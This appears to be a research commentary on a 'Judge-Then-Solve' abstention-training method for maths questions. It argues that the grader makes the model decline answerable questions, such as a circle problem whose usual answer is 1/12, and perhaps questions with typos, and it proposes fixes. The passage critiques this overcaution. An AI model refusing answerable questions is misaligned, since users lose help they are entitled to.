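Judge-Then-Solve may be too strict for this kind of question. Gu and colleagues describe a problem about the probability that three points all lie less than a circle's radius apart. The problem doesn't specify how the points were chosen, but the usual reading is that they lie at random on the circle, which gives 1/12. The trained model abstained, which Gu and colleagues present as a success. A reply of "1/12, if the points are random on the circle" would be more useful, but it would earn no reward because the grader treats any number as a failure to abstain. Saparina and Lapata's method, which trains models to list possible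 readings, does reward answers like this one.

The same strictness could lead the model to decline questions with typos if it learns to treat any irregularity as a fault. A simple precaution would be to add misspelled copies of sound questions to the training data and lower the reward when the model declines them. A developer could also include such copies among the 200 sound questions used to set the threshold for the stopping rules. Running the rules on the copies first would show how many answerable questions they currently stop.
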